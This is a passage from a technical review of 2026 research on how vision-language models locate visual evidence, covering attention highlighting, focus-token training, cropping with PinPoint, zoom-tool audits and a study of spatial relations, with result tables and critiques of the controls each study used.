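Half of the models answered using images highlighted by a different model. The software for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 leaked memory when Liu and colleagues extracted attention, so they used Qwen2.5-VL to highlight the images for both families. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT gained the most, 11.1 points. On its own it had answered 38.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 73.4 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Its gain shows that a weak model answers better when a stronger one marks the relevant region, but not that LLaVA-NeXT could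 use its own attention. The tests of VEA on noisy and partly hidden images have the same problem because they also used this LLaVA-NeXT model. The four Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own attention, gained 5.5 points on average, so the method does work without highlights from another model.

The main experiments don't include a version that highlights a random region, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from marking the right place and how much from darkening part of a crowded page. The weaker result for last-layer attention suggests that the place matters, though that method also uses a hard mask. Precision seems to matter less. Removing the blur lowered the score by 5.1 points, about twice as much as removing the outlier filter (2.5) or layer selection (2.4).

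All four test sets are about reading text, where the answer is usually written in one spot. VEA may help less when the evidence is spread over the image.

### Training the model to look first

Other researchers train the model itself to locate the evidence before it reasons. For *Faithful-MR1* (2026), a team from Alibaba and three universities had Gemini 3 Flash draw boxes around the relevant regions in about 19,000 training examples, then trained Qwen2.5-VL models in two stages.

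In the first stage, the model produces a special focus token before its reasoning. The text of this token is irrelevant, and only its attention counts. If $s$ is the share of that attention that falls on the boxed patches, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{focus}}=-\tau\log s-(1-\tau)\log(1-s),\qquad \tau=0.8$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when $s$ equals the target of 0.8. It rises to 1.33 for a token that gives the boxed patches only a fifth of its attention. The model that confuses the cup with the plate therefore has a higher loss, as it does with the alignment decoder of Kervadec and colleagues.

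The second stage uses GRPO, with several attempts at each question. The researchers run each attempt through the model twice, once with the original image and once with the boxed regions masked. They measure how much the mask changes the model's probabilities at each word. Words with a large change depend on the evidence. An attempt earns an extra reward if its answer is correct and these words give the image more than twice as much attention as the other words do.

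The boxes determine which words count toward this reward, but those words can attend to any part of the image. An attempt can therefore earn the reward while its words attend to the plate instead of the cup.

The table shows the average score on seven benchmarks, five of them mathematical, for the model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.5 |
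| Reward for correct answers only | 47.9 |
| The same, after ordinary fine-tuning on the first-stage data | 48.6 |
| The same, with the focus token and its loss | 49.2 |
| The same, with the attention reward as well | 51.3 |

Learning to look first, the part that uses the boxes most directly, added 0.6 points. The attention reward added 2.1.

The researchers attribute the gain to better use of evidence. On 788 geometry and other diagram problems, a language model checked which facts from the image each response got right and which of those it used in its argument. *Faithful-MR1* used 66.7 per cent of the facts it got right, compared with 63.3 per cent for the original model, and its accuracy was 45.1 per cent, compared with 26.5 per cent for the original. But a rival training method raised accuracy to 41.9 per cent while its use of facts stayed about the same, at 62.9 per cent. Most of the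 improvement in accuracy is therefore possible without better use of evidence.

*Decompose, Look, and Reason*, published in April 2026, describes a model that alternates between text and image several times in one answer. The model writes a premise to check, such as "the cup is next to the plate". A small added network uses the model's internal vector for that premise to gather matching information from the image into 32 new vectors. The model receives these vectors, writes what follows from them and moves to the next premise. Because the gathered information is stored as vectors rather than as a cropped image, a person can inspect the premises and the added network's attention but not the information itself.

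Training has three stages. The researchers first train only the added network, with a contrastive loss that pulls its vectors towards the vector of the correct answer. They then fine-tune the whole model on worked examples. Finally they use reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and a small bonus when the network's attention resembles that of SigLIP, a caption-scoring model. In this last stage they also vary the visual vectors at random, so that the model can discover better ones:

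$$z=\frac{\mu+\epsilon}{\lVert\mu+\epsilon\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the vector the network outputs and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Dividing by the length keeps every vector the same size, so only its direction changes.

The finished model beat the original, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, by 2.6 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks, but it did not improve steadily with each stage. On the mathematical benchmark MathVista, it scored 65.1 after the second stage, below the original model's 79.2, and reached 82.7 only after reinforcement learning. When the first stage was skipped, scores after the second stage were 1 to 2 points lower.

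### Why a masking test needs a random control

The researchers also tested whether the added network attends to regions that matter. On V*, whose questions depend on small details, they masked the regions the network attended to most. As a control, they masked the same number of random regions.

| What they masked | Accuracy on V* (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.8 | |
| Random regions | 77.7 | 6.1 |
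| Regions with the most attention | 36.5 | 47.3 |

Hiding part of any image removes information and makes the image unlike those in the training data, so accuracy can fall wherever the mask lands. The random-mask control measures this general damage, and the remaining 41.2 of the 47.3 points depend on which regions the mask covered.

The random-mask control is lenient on V*, because a random mask seldom covers a small object. A stricter control would hide other objects of similar size and prominence. Masking also hides the evidence from the entire model, including the ordinary visual tokens. So the test shows that the map marks regions the model needs, but not that the information reached the answer through the 32 added vectors.

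### Cropping, the rest of the scene and the cost

When the background is only dimmed, the model still has to process every visual token. PinPoint, the method in *Focus, Don't Prune* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), discards part of the image instead. It slides a window of 10 × 10 visual tokens across the image, and a small trained module compares each window with the question. PinPoint selects windows, starting with the best match, until the area enclosing them passes 60 per cent of the image. It then runs the vision encoder again on that area alone and gives the result to the language model.

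The module learns from labelled boxes, which cover both the answer and the supporting details around it. If $E^t$ is its vector for the question, $E^v_{\text{pos}}$ the vector of the right window and $E^v_{\text{neg}}$ that of a wrong one, part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{intra}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(E^t,E^v_{\text{pos}})/\tau)}{\sum_{\text{neg}}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(E^t,E^v_{\text{neg}})/\tau)}$$

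This resembles CLIP's loss, but the wrong choices are other regions of the same image, so matching a question about the cup to the plate raises the loss. Only this module is trained, which took 1.33 hours of GPU time for one dataset.

Some questions need the whole scene. A crop cannot show whether it is a rainy day, and a tight crop of the cup would remove the plate that a question mentions. Finding the region also takes extra computation. The table covers both problems for LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion parameters. The overview version also gives the language model a low-resolution view of the whole image. ViCrop, a rival method, locates the region by running the full model several times.

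| Test (score out of 100) | Whole image | PinPoint | PinPoint with overview | ViCrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infographics | 25.5 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 25.5 |
| Single-page documents | 66.3 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 59.4 |
| Multi-page documents | 37.6 | 38.7 | 39.8 | 36.6 |
| Photographs | 76.0 | 76.1 | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| Computation, relative to the whole image | 1 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 3.3 to 4.5 |

PinPoint with the overview scored best on all four tests and still took less computation than the ordinary model. Without the overview, it cut average response time from 570 to 382 milliseconds. Locating the region first can therefore save time, as long as that step takes little computation and shrinks the input to the language model.

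PinPoint did less well with Qwen2-VL, a stronger model. Without the overview, it used about half the computation but scored lower on every test than Qwen2-VL did with the whole image. Scores fell least on photographs (76.9 to 76.2) and most on multi-page documents (77.8 to 67.2). A model that already handles a full page well gains little from a smaller view and can miss evidence outside it.

Most of PinPoint's gain on infographics came from encoding the selected area again. With the original vectors for the same area, LLaVA-NeXT scored 26.0, barely more than with the whole image. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the first pass through the encoder, which mixes information from irrelevant parts of the image into each patch vector. The module picked the right area in 84 to 98 per cent of cases, but an area that covers 60 per cent of the image is much easier to find than a small object such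 as a cup.

VEA runs the model a second time for every question. *Faithful-MR1* adds no computation when the model answers, because the extra pass with a masked image happens only in training.

### Models that zoom

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 popularised "thinking with images", an approach in which the model itself selects which parts of an image to examine as it reasons. It calls a tool that crops and enlarges part of the image and returns the result as a new image. Qwen3-VL was released already trained to use such a tool, and several research teams have trained Qwen2.5-VL to do so through reinforcement learning.

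In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers depend on the crops. They ran six open models without the cropping tool, with it, and with a version that returned a random crop of the same shape instead of the one requested. The table shows accuracy on V* and how often models given random crops used up their allowed tool calls.

| Model | No tool (%) | Tool (%) | Random crops (%) | Calls used up (%) |
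|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

Random crops made almost no difference to DeepEyes and Thyme, so their answers came from the original image. Accuracy collapsed for the last three models, partly because they often detected that the crop was not the one they had requested, asked again, and reached the limit without giving an answer. When Wang and colleagues forced a final answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal, so these models do seem to rely on what the tool returns.

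A finer test measures the value of a single crop. Let $g$ be the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option. The researchers compared how much $g$ rose after the real crop and after a random one, with all earlier text unchanged:

$$\mathrm{VEG}=\Delta g_{\text{real crop}}-\Delta g_{\text{random crop}}$$

In DeepEyes, $g$ rose by 0.41 after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one, so calling the tool raised the model's confidence in the right answer almost regardless of which crop it returned. In Qwen3-VL-8B, $g$ rose by 0.20 after a real crop and by close to zero after a random one. But in 64 per cent of its calls, the model already strongly favoured the correct option, so the crop could add almost nothing.

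Wang and colleagues conclude that a minority of attempts produces the gains. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the 21 per cent of attempts they class as well calibrated account for the whole 6.9-point improvement. This result follows partly from their definition, because an attempt qualifies only if it includes a crop that moved the model towards the correct option, and the tool would be expected to raise accuracy in such attempts.

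The audit does not cover the leading closed models. Its step-by-step test requires the probabilities of individual words, and both crop tests require control over the images that the tool returns. OpenAI gives outsiders neither for o3 and o4-mini, so Wang and colleagues leave open whether the answers of closed models depend on their crops.

Training with a zoom tool can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to zooming. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL at 21 points during such training, each time with and without the tool. They split the improvement with the tool into two parts:

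$$f_{\text{with}}(t)=f_{\text{without}}(t)+\Delta_{\text{tool}}(t)$$

Most of the improvement also appeared when the model had no tool. The rest was an increase in the tool's advantage, mainly because tool calls spoiled fewer answers that the model would have got right without them. The tool's ability to correct wrong answers grew little.

### When the first crop is wrong

Errors in the first step can carry over to the second. If the model crops the plate and takes it for the cup, a close-up only makes the wrong colour easier to read. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's first crop on V* with either a correct one or one without the target, and checked whether the next piece of reasoning treated the target as present.

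| Model | Target missed when present (%) | Target reported when absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 |
| FaithTWI, the researchers' own model | 8.7 | 2.2 |

DeepEyes almost always reported that the target was present and CodeV almost never did, so neither was checking the crop. CodeV did not check it even though its developers had rewarded it for cropping the right region. Human annotators then looked at the cases where the first crop showed the wrong region. DeepEyes continued as if the target were there in 91 per cent of them, and PixelReasoner did so in 85 per cent.

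DeepEyes often answers before it locates the evidence, which helps to explain its errors. In 88 per cent of questions, it had stated or implied an answer before the tool returned anything, and 95 per cent of those answers became the final one. PixelReasoner answered this early in only 22 per cent of questions, so its errors need another explanation.

Zhao and colleagues blame the training questions. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent, while the rate at which it reported absent targets rose from 51.7 to 100 per cent. A model that can answer from the whole image earns its reward even if it ignores the crop. They therefore generated new questions about small details and kept a question only while the current model needed the crop:

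$$\mathrm{acc}(\text{image and correct crop})-\mathrm{acc}(\text{image alone})\ \geq\ \delta$$

About 23 per cent of the questions they checked passed. They also rewarded the model for answering correctly without the tool when it did not need it. They added questions whose evidence they had hidden, for which the correct reply is that the question cannot be answered.

The resulting model, FaithTWI, zoomed again in 92.4 per cent of cases where the first crop showed the wrong region. On HR-Bench 8K, a test with very large images, it scored 77.3 per cent, compared with 67.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from. It scored 71.5 per cent without the zoom tool, so roughly 6 of the 9 points came from zooming and the rest from better use of the whole image.

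The selection rule mattered less for noticing wrong crops than the title suggests. Before reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed a recovery from a bad first crop. Without these examples, the model reported seeing absent targets 96.3 per cent of the time. With the examples but without the selection rule or the reward for answering directly, the rate was 7.4 per cent. The full method lowered it to 2.2 per cent.

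### Whether spatial questions need a location

All of these methods assume that finding an object helps answer questions about it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) questioned this in *Grounding Isn't Knowing* for spatial relations, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate. They gave models 614 photographs, each with a target object and a reference object, and asked them to draw a box around each object and, as a separate task, to choose the right relation from four options. They then replaced the target's visual tokens with an average image token, which removed the object but kept the rest of the scene.

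The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The localization score is the average of the shares of predicted boxes that overlap the true box by at least 50, 70 and 90 per cent.

| Tokens replaced | Target located (%) | Relation correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 96.1 |
| The target | 19.6 | 94.8 |
| The target and a margin of one token around it | 2.6 | 89.7 |
| Random tokens, as many as in the row above | 83.3 | 94.5 |

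Removing the target ruined the boxes but hardly affected accuracy on relations, which fell noticeably only when the researchers also removed some of the surroundings. The two LLaVA-1.5 models were just as stable on relations, but this means little because their accuracy was low to begin with. Before any change, the smaller model chose the right relation 24.8 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would, and the larger one only 40.2 per cent.

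The replacement may also have left a clue, since a block of average tokens in the middle of a table marks where the object used to be, and a rough position is enough to choose between left and right. The vision encoder had already spread some information about the object into neighbouring tokens, which would explain why removing the margin did more harm.

Another experiment limits the conclusion. The researchers blocked the text from attending to the objects' tokens in every layer, which also hides any blank left in their place. Performance on both tasks then dropped sharply, and by more than when they blocked random tokens. They conclude that a model needs to connect the question to the objects but doesn't need their exact outlines.

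They also found differences between locating objects and identifying relations. A probe could read a patch's position from Qwen's activity best at about layer 10, while the correct relation became readable only after layer 19. Only two attention heads ranked among the ten most influential for both tasks. Switching off the heads that mattered for locating objects still lowered accuracy on relations, so the tasks depend on some common processing.

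For methods that locate first, the result suggests that a loose highlight works better than a tight box, at least on questions about layout. The experiment did not include questions that depend on detail, such as the colour of a small cup, so it offers little evidence about them. The photographs were also simple, with one target and one reference object in each. In a scene with three cups, the model would first have to work out which cup the question refers to, and the researchers leave crowded scenes as an open question.
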